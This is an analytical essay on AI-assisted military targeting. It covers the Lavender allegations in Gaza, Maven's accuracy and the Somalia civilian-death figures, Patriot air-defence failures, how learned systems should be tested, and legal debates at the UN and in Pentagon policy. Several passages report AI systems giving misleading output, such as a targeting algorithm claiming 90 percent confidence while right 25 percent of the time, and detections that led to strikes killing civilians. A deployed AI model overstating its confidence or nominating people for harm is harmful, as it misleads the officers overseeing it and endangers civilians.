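The claim appeared in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found 90 percent correct. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence for each name.

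The figure of 20 seconds comes from one of the six, a senior officer the magazine calls B., who said "I had zero added value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval. B. used the time to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. This check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. described as a common error. Ten minutes of the same check would not have caught that error, so what the reviewer checked mattered at least as much as how long the review took.

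If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias isn't the main explanation either. The officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and their commanders did not require them to look for the errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that if staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because procedures require it, the cause is a decision by senior commanders and not an operator's psychology.

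Another of the officers defended the practice by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower. But 100 analysts working 12 hours a day could have given each of the 37,000 names a full hour in about a month. That might have been too slow for the government, but it suggests that the short reviews were a choice about priorities.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack, and said it used no AI that tried to predict whether a person was a terrorist. According to an IDF (2024) article last updated in October 2026, an analyst must independently examine whatever the software suggests, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the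 target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, and each strike needs its own assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

The two accounts are less contradictory than they seem, because the military describes what its rules require while the officers describe what they say they did. B. also said that permission to bomb depended on a check of the expected collateral damage, so the 20 seconds covered only confirming a person's identity. But the military's denial that it uses predictive AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that the magazine obtained on video. In it, the commander of an Israeli military data-science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that it had helped identify Hamas commanders in 2021.

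The dispute resumed in autumn 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff talk about the killing of civilians in Gaza. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that Israel's supporters think the anonymity discredits the testimony, while supporters of the Palestinians accuse the film of shielding war criminals. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* raises the more useful objection that the 24 speak about different subjects, so they don't all corroborate one another. Only some of their testimony concerns AI. One of the directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote many of the earlier investigations, so the film isn't independent confirmation of them.

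According to Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the military replied that the witnesses usually described only the initial intelligence stages, not the later ones in which planners, legal advisers and commanders consider a strike. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an article hostile to the film, reports the Guardian's answer that the participants included people involved in final authorisation. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026), though critics of Lavender, also place it at an early stage, with other systems turning its results into scheduled attacks.

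Later stages of review would be a good answer to the charge of rubber-stamping if someone rechecked the target's identity. If the lawyers and commanders accepted the identification and considered only the expected harm, they would not have noticed that Lavender had identified the wrong man. The military's article says commanders must consider intelligence about the target, but it doesn't say whether anyone repeats the analyst's work.

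*What is Human in Judgment?* says in a footnote, citing a Washington Post investigation, that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. But according to The Jerusalem Post, that investigation also found that senior Israeli officers had debated whether the software's recommendations got enough scrutiny. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems. It seems reasonable to believe that some officers spent about 20 seconds on some names in the first weeks of the war, but not that this was the average for every Israeli strike.

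### Training and certification

Training in a system's known faults should carry over well. Instructors could have taught Patriot crews about the system's known misclassifications, and they can likewise warn target reviewers about phones that change hands and database entries that nobody has updated. Knowing which specific faults to look for is more useful to a reviewer than general advice to be sceptical.

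Practice is harder to arrange for target reviewers than for Patriot crews. In a live exercise, a Patriot crew can learn within minutes which drones were friendly. Reviewers seldom find out whether a nomination was correct, so instructors would need old files for which investigators had later established the truth. The files would have to include many correct nominations, because trainees who saw only notorious mistakes would learn to reject everything.

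Kahn's essay describes how people are trained to leave a machine alone. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it better than they do, but they monitor the launch closely. The Navy can justify this because it has seen the computer perform the same manoeuvre many times, and a pilot notices at once if something goes wrong. A targeting staff that told its reviewers not to intervene would have neither advantage.

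Software can be certified, as well as the people who use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. That would be valuable, but the West Point results suggest a risk. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding to a label, since the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

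Officers would probably respond to a certificate in the same way, even when they used the software somewhere its testers had never considered, so a general mark of approval could worsen automation bias. A certificate that listed the objects, terrain and data sources used in the tests would be safer, especially if it expired whenever engineers retrained the model.

### Second opinions and slower defaults

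Patriot crews could get a well-informed second opinion from one place, the Air Force, but no single office knows where all the schools and clinics are. A targeting staff would need help from people such as regional specialists, researchers who can search local-language listings, and civilian-harm teams with current imagery. It would also help if some of them worked outside the command that wanted the targets. The British-led shifts in 2003 had some of this independence, even though they used the same equipment as the Americans.

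The live AI "red team" that Summers proposes could test each nomination against legal, ethical and strategic criteria faster than any legal adviser. But if it searched the same database as the software that made the nomination, it would miss the same outdated entries. Reviewers might also check less carefully once they knew a second program had looked for problems. The red team would be most useful if it had access to other sources and reported what it had searched, so that a reviewer could see if nobody had checked for a school.

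Slower default modes have a discouraging record in air defence. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when one of them shot down the British Tornado in 2003. The Army then introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control, but a battery still shot down the American F/A-18. Although its crew had more say over the decision, they were still looking at a false track.

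Slowing down is more promising in target review, because a reviewer can use an extra hour to order a new satellite image or call someone who knows the area. Mistaken caution also usually does less harm there. The cadets' habit of rejecting good advice could lead to the loss of a ship under missile attack, but a headquarters that wrongly rejects a barracks as a target today can usually strike it tomorrow. This doesn't hold for a missile launcher that is about to move, so a sensible default would be slow review for buildings, with exceptions for targets that are both dangerous and mobile.

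A commander could adopt such a default without new technology, but armed forces are buying AI largely to save time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see AI as an opportunity to revisit the decades-old 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes, and they expect the change to preserve quality and human judgement. They may be right if the time saved comes from retyping data and matching aircraft to targets. If planners instead cut the time for developing and nominating targets, reviewers will lose the main advantage they have over a Patriot crew.

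## Whether a record of reliability carries over to learned systems

The more often targeting software is wrong, the more useful an extra hour of review is. A system's good record is evidence of its reliability only against the threats and in the conditions it has already met. People who expect AI targeting support to be reliable sometimes cite automated air defence, which has protected ships and bases for decades, but one such system, Patriot, failed badly when the threats and conditions changed.

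### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery defending the air base there never tried to intercept the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

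When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object is there, the computer accepts it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so every tick came out about a ten-millionth of a second short.

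After eight hours the clock was wrong by 0.0275 seconds, which moved the range gate by 55 metres. After 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, enough to lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its clock was off by 0.3433 seconds and its range gate by 687 metres.

The software fault would hardly have mattered in the European war that engineers designed Patriot for, and the system could have built up a perfect record there despite it. They expected Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move to a new site every few hours. A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, and the range gate's shift grows in proportion to both the target's speed and the running time. GAO's figures, scaled down, give a shift of roughly 11 metres after four hours of operation against the fastest of those aircraft.

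Rebooting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Israeli crews had recorded the drift, and the Army's Patriot office received their data two weeks before the attack. The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. *Machine Failing* blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

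American commanders had less data on Patriot's performance than the Israelis did. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and the commanders had decided against attaching external ones because they feared this would shut the system down. But once investigators knew about the fault, they could find the exact calculation responsible and work out how the error grew with each hour of operation, which is much harder to do with a learned system.

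### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Patriot did well against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But nine engagements are a small sample. A system that stops only 72 percent of such missiles would still have about a one in twenty chance of stopping nine in a row.

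Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, in the same 30 days. This number affects how far a crew can trust the label "hostile", even if the software never changes. Suppose that the software detects every missile and classifies each sortie once. If M is the number of missiles, S the number of sorties and f the share of sorties that the software wrongly calls hostile, the share of hostile labels that are correct is

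M / (M + S × f).

The error rates in this table are illustrative, not measurements of Patriot.

| Sorties wrongly called hostile | False alarms | Hostile labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 of 50, or 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 of about 13, or 69% |

With the nine missiles Iraq fired, software that classifies 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft correctly would still be wrong in more than four out of five alarms. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, 96 percent of the same software's alarms would have been correct. The Army had prepared for a war closer to the 900-missile case. The board wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

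Counting one classification per sortie probably understates the total, since about 60 batteries were in the field and each could observe the same aircraft repeatedly. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. That is a very low rate per sortie, but almost one in five of the targets it fired at was friendly, since by the board's account it fired at only 11, the nine missiles and those two aircraft.

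The Army later restricted automatic fire. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews may now engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they usually engage ballistic and radar-seeking missiles automatically. This makes sense because friendly forces are unlikely to fire ballistic missiles over their own batteries. But the restriction protects friendly aircraft only if the software classifies them correctly. In 2003 it misclassified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-seeking missile, categories that crews still usually engage automatically.

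The same arithmetic applies to software that searches images. In a region with 20 missile launchers and 100,000 lorries, a detector that finds every launcher and mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher would report 120 launchers, of which 100 would be lorries. In a test on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, 99.9 percent of its reports would be correct. An officer who relied on that test result would be badly misled, even though the detector makes errors at the same rate in the field as in the test.

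### What learning adds

Learned systems have these problems too, and others that come from training. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that developers might need 10,000 accurately labelled images to train a single algorithm. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. An analyst who has never seen a tank without a turret can still recognise one from its tracks and hull, but a model may fail if its training images contained nothing similar.

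More images help, but developers can't photograph every combination of weather, damage, camouflage and camera angle in advance, and the enemy has a reason to create new ones. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who argued that the battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and check a system.

A model may also give no warning when conditions differ from those in its training data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an Air Force exercise in which a targeting algorithm was right 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence in its answers. The official who described the exercise said the errors came from training on the wrong data. An officer who saw only the confidence estimate would have had good reason to approve a target the algorithm nominated.

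Updates are another difficulty. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War, and each installation took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. But Patriot's engineers could say which calculation they had changed, whereas retraining a detector to cope with snow may also change how it performs over sand. Striveworks (2026), a company that sells retraining software, announced that it had delivered retrained models to Navy vessels within hours. That speed helps when conditions change, but the model in use today may have almost no record. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's staff cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine, so an accuracy figure for "Maven" may come from a model that is no longer in use.

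The hardest problem is that no sensor measures whether a building is military or a man is a fighter, because that depends on what people do in the building or which organisation the man belongs to. A model learns to reproduce the labels that people gave to its training examples, so it may learn what barracks tend to look like without any information about who is inside. In air defence, a radar measures where an object is, and the computer can calculate its speed and course from repeated measurements. The software still has to infer that the object is hostile, but there is much less doubt when it is falling steeply towards a base at five times the speed of sound.

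A strike in Syria in October 2019 illustrates the difference. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports, citing Manson's book, that during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

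If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. The fatal mistake was to treat the people inside as a threat, and a vehicle detector can't establish whether they were.

An AI system that combines several sources can still mislead analysts. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system using signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had plenty of data about the ship, but the claim about its cargo was inferred.

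### Maven's accuracy figures

Published figures for Maven's accuracy range from under 10 percent to about 80 percent, and the highest is one of the oldest. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that, a week into combat trials in December 2017, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video from the Middle East with about 80 percent accuracy.

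Manson's book reports much worse performance from the same generation of models. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, gives Manson's figures as below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. According to Lawfare's account of the book, more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, although one algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

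These figures can all be true, partly because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose a video shows 100 trucks, and a model marks 200 objects as trucks, 80 of them correctly. It has found 80 percent of the trucks, but 60 percent of its detections are wrong. The first number matters most to a commander who is afraid of missing an attack, and the second matters most to anyone who might be in one of the 120 places wrongly marked as having a truck.

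The best comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Bloomberg reported on in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and human analysts 84 percent. According to the Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg judged that the technology was improving but had a long way to go. Image recognition has advanced a great deal since then, so Maven's current models are probably better, but that general progress doesn't show how much better they are in a given place and season.

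More recent official figures measure use and output. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a user count that a Pentagon official gave in September, about five times the 2025 figure. In March, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compared the Iran campaign with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *The AI War on Iran* (Democracy Now!) quotes his claim that one person had done the work for twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people had once done in six months. Even if his claim is right, it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Wide use is also weak evidence of reliability, since Patriot was in wide use when it failed at Dhahran.

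### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action, tried to look at results instead of detections by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Manson's reporting to date the arrival to December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. Developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so conditions there should have been fairly similar to those in the training data.

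Airwars examined the strikes attributed to American forces in the two years on either side of that date, using its minimum count of civilian deaths. The first three rows below give its figures, as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
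| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The other 19 or so reflect a rise in that rate. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, but if the strikes were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap that large perhaps a quarter of the time.

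Shabibi names several other possible causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

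The timing suggests that the new rules mattered. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes between the designation in spring 2017 and the end of that year, and 47 in 2018, which is almost the same monthly rate. The first jump therefore came before Maven. Amnesty then counted 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019, a second rise that the designation doesn't readily explain. The Intercept (2019) reported on one of the earlier strikes, which killed three men on 12 November 2017 as they slept near farmland they had been irrigating. Amnesty blamed the broader mandate for such incidents.

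Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider investigation with similar findings. It covered 884 air operations and linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and the harm commanders were allowed to accept. The investigation also used Airwars's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

According to Lawfare, special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, so some of the strikes counted after it arrived probably had no help from AI. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role.

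The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the whole American campaign, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents with reasonably good evidence, while the US military had confirmed five. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for four years alone, so Airwars seems to have included incidents with weaker evidence or revised its records since. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* counted 63 strikes in 2019 and 0 to 29 civilian deaths.

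The comparison can't show that Maven killed anyone who would otherwise have lived. But it would be a mistake to exclude every death attributed to the increase in strikes, because Maven was meant to help find more targets faster. If it did, the software led to some of those strikes. A fair estimate would separate these from the strikes that the looser rules would have produced anyway.

### Claims that AI reduces civilian harm

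Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny quotes the statement, which includes no figures. Shabibi replies that there is no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly describes Somalia, but it doesn't show that AI can't do either.

The more serious case for AI is based on the causes of civilian deaths. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 report from a research organisation that works for the US military, reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen and looked for causes that AI might address. In one incident, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. Software that compared the pilot's aim point with the threat's reported position could plausibly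 have caught the error. Identifying preventable mistakes shows where a tool might help, but it doesn't establish how many lives the tool has saved, and the tool may introduce new mistakes.

Lawfare also published a commentary on the Minab school strike that blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce harm. This is compatible with the Somalia figures. A program that looks for signs of civilians could save lives when a campaign's rules are strict, but one that finds targets faster could lead to more deaths if the rules are loose.

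### How a learned system could earn its own record

Testers can gather evidence about a learned system faster than they could about Patriot, because they can run a detector on 10,000 archived images overnight but cannot fire 10,000 ballistic missiles at a battery. If the detector makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The trials must be independent, however, and 3,000 frames from one drone flight over one valley are so alike that they are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

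Testers should therefore use images from places, seasons and sensors that the developers kept out of the training data. They should report results for each condition separately, because a good average can hide a failure in snow. The test needs a realistic proportion of ordinary lorries and houses to avoid the mistake in the launcher example. Testers should also check that the model's confidence estimates match its accuracy. For example, about nine in ten of the detections rated at 90 percent should be correct.

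For a category like "military building", testers need to check the model against something other than the military's own target database. If that database lists a school as a barracks, a model scored against it is marked correct for calling the school a barracks. Local records or site visits would be slower and more expensive to use, but could reveal the error.

Brookings recommends adversarial testing, in which a red team tries to make the system fail as an enemy would. The team could use decoys and camouflage against an image detector, or plant false records among the public data for a system like the one that misjudged the Chinese ship. Retrained models should have to pass the old tests as well as new ones for the conditions that prompted the retraining. Staff in a war may not have time for all of this, but they could run a fixed set of old cases within hours and keep the previous model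 in case the new one does worse.

Good test results still wouldn't settle how a system performs in use. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile-defence systems need very different software settings in field tests and in real operations. A cautious next step would be to run a new model during real operations without showing its nominations to the people who approve strikes. Investigators could later compare each nomination with what was found at the location. Nobody would die because of the model's errors, but the trial would take time and would miss the model's effects on its users.

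There is little sign that the Pentagon does this systematically. According to an analysis in the Republic of Agora (2025), the department has done limited work to identify and reduce AI errors, and errors are likely to become more common when AI moves into a new field such as war. A Just Security article on AI targeting and protected emblems, such as the red cross, criticizes the lack of a clear standard for measuring compliance.

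To learn whether a system reduces civilian harm, the Pentagon would have to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules of engagement. It could introduce the software to units in random order, log every use, and let outsiders count the dead. In Somalia, this could have separated Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. It is largely too late to do this with Maven as a whole, since *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. But the Pentagon could still test new features this way, such as the checks for stale intelligence that Palantir added after Minab.

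The same article objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause and allow an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would be especially useful for a learned system, because investigators could preserve the model and its data before retraining replaced them.

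## Whether legal acceptance of the older systems carries over

No treaty specifically restricts Aegis, Patriot or Phalanx, and in more than forty years no international court has ruled on whether their automatic modes are lawful. The closest case came after the Vincennes accident, when Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, mainly under treaties on civil aviation. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court gave judgment. Governments have evidently accepted automated air defence in some sense. Whether this helps the legal case for AI targeting support depends on what they accepted and why they thought it was lawful.

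### What long use can prove

Much of the law of war is in treaties, but customary law also binds states, including those that have signed no treaty on the subject. A customary rule needs both a general practice among states and a belief among them that the practice is a matter of law. Practice alone isn't enough. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice pointed out that states follow many diplomatic ceremonies almost without exception, but out of courtesy or tradition rather than legal duty.

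A navy doesn't need a customary rule to justify using the Phalanx gun. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a weapon is unlawful because states have prohibited it, not because they have failed to authorise it. The long use of Phalanx is therefore useful mainly as evidence that no prohibition exists. If governments believed that the law forbade a machine to select and engage a target, some of them would probably have objected to the gun, but more than 20 countries bought it.

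Those countries let a supervised gun shoot at incoming missiles, which doesn't show whether they think an officer may approve killing a person because software gave that person a high score. Only a few states are known to use such software. They have used it for a few years and keep most of the details secret. A government's silence counts as acceptance of a practice only if the government knew about it and had reason to respond.

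Governments also try to avoid creating custom by accident. According to a UN transcript of talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on a text but did not want this taken as acknowledging that the text reflected settled customary law. If agreeing to a written rule doesn't prove that a government regards it as custom, then buying a gun is even weaker evidence of that.

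### Existing weapons as a legal counterexample

In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof defined autonomous weapons broadly, found that armed forces already had them, and noted that their use had attracted little criticism. Crootof argued that this undermines the claim that such weapons are inherently unlawful. It also makes a ban less likely, in Crootof's view, because governments won't want to give up effective weapons they already use lawfully.

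The argument works only if "autonomous weapon" is defined broadly. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, told a British parliamentary committee that the American definition covers some systems already in service. The British government had reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. No weapon in service could do that, so Britain could say it had no lethal autonomous weapons, although the Royal Navy uses Phalanx. A government can't consistently use the narrow definition to reassure the public and the broad one to argue that autonomous weapons have long been lawful.

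Under the broad definition, Crootof's argument is sound but limited. The law forbids a weapon in itself if nobody could direct it at a military target or limit its effects, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. Phalanx shows that a weapon can select its own targets without having any of these faults. But most unlawful attacks involve lawful weapons, as when someone fires a rifle at a civilian. The dispute over Maven is about whether staff who rely on its recommendations still check their targets as the law requires. Hardly anyone argues that software which recommends targets is unlawful in itself, so the lawfulness of Phalanx does not help settle the dispute.

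### Why the Pentagon exempts ship and base defence

American policy is better evidence of why a government accepted these systems. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that needs no further intervention by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Sari (2026) points out that the directive also defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

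Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon system twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defensive systems from this review under several conditions:

- An operator must be able to intervene and stop an engagement.
- The targets must be materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
- The system must be defending a crewed vehicle or ship, or a fixed installation with people in it.
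- The attack must be time-critical, or a "saturation" attack meant to overwhelm the defenders by numbers.

Phalanx and Auto-Special fit these conditions almost exactly. Patriot fits them less closely because it can fire on crewed aircraft and often defends a wide area instead of a single base.

Naval practice couldn't show whether governments accepted automatic fire because it was used only in narrow circumstances or because an officer answers for it. The exemption suggests that the Pentagon thought both mattered, since a system that hunted for tanks would still need senior approval even if an officer supervised it. But this is one government's policy, and the exemption waives only a management review. The weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review.

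The directive governs weapon systems, so it largely does not cover AI targeting support such as Maven, which is not a weapon by itself. The directive does say that a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets and point them out to an operator. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, so treating Maven as part of one would make little difference. The Pentagon exempts them because a person selects the target, which is a weak reason if that person has little time or information to support disagreeing.

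The directive also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported for CNN in May 2026 that the 2023 version was still in effect and left the meaning of "appropriate" open. A Pentagon official told CNN that, under the directive, a human operator had always been in the loop. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of weapons that need no further human intervention. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated.

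The Pentagon has revised its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* revealed that the Pentagon had approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it. A chapter on the future describes AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If software did begin attacking buildings while an officer monitored it, the arrangement would probably count as an autonomous weapon system under the directive, and the exemption for defending ships and bases wouldn't cover it.

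### Older systems in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. Existing weapons come up mostly in disputes over definitions. Russia has long argued that states should not place special restrictions on highly automated systems already in service. Russia repeated in September 2026 that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for additional limits, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

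A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a draft called the *Rolling text* (December 2025). The *Rolling text* covers weapons that, together with their other components, can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets, so a cruiser's crew wouldn't take Aegis outside the definition by entering a target speed and course.

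On the group's last day in September 2026, its chair recorded that the definition depended on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. Under the definition, Aegis is covered even if a crew never switches on Auto-Special, and its defensive purpose doesn't exclude it.

The definition excludes some homing weapons, those that attack a specific target or group of targets chosen by people. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers had identified, and explained that a weapon that picks its own targets from a whole class would not be excluded. A missile fired at one known radar would probably be excluded, while the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for any enemy radar, would not. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Ireland's objection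 that this creates a loophole. The longer a weapon operates after launch, and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. The missile that missed a Yugoslav radar and came down in Sofia is an extreme case.

The proposed rules would apply to any weapon that falls under the definition, but that wouldn't make the weapon unlawful. The December draft also allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so governments could still exempt missile defence by name. Türkiye said it understands the September text to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a human has already authorised. That interpretation would cover a ship's gun, but it is only one government's view.

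Software that recommends targets to an officer is outside the definition, because the officer intervenes before anything fires. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support can become an autonomous weapon in practice if the officer approves everything. A definition based on capability can't easily deal with this, since the software has the same capabilities whether or not the officer checks its output.

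The final September text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the states that weakened the text. References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability disappeared. It would probably have been easier to show that a rule-based system met those requirements than that a learned one did, so the cuts removed one of the few places where the text might have treated the two differently. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility in how people exercise judgement, even though the text wasn't binding.

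The review conference in November 2026 left the legal position unsettled. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) says the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution.

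That majority is ambiguous evidence about existing law. It suggests that most governments don't think the long use of air defence systems has settled what is acceptable. But a government that asks for a new prohibition may also be conceding that none exists yet.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants some of the limits within which older systems operate to become compulsory. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed two additions to the draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars.

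The law permits attacks on objects other than missiles, including civilian ones that an enemy is using for military purposes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A missile can't change its status this way, so a decision to let a weapon attack missiles is much less likely to become outdated.

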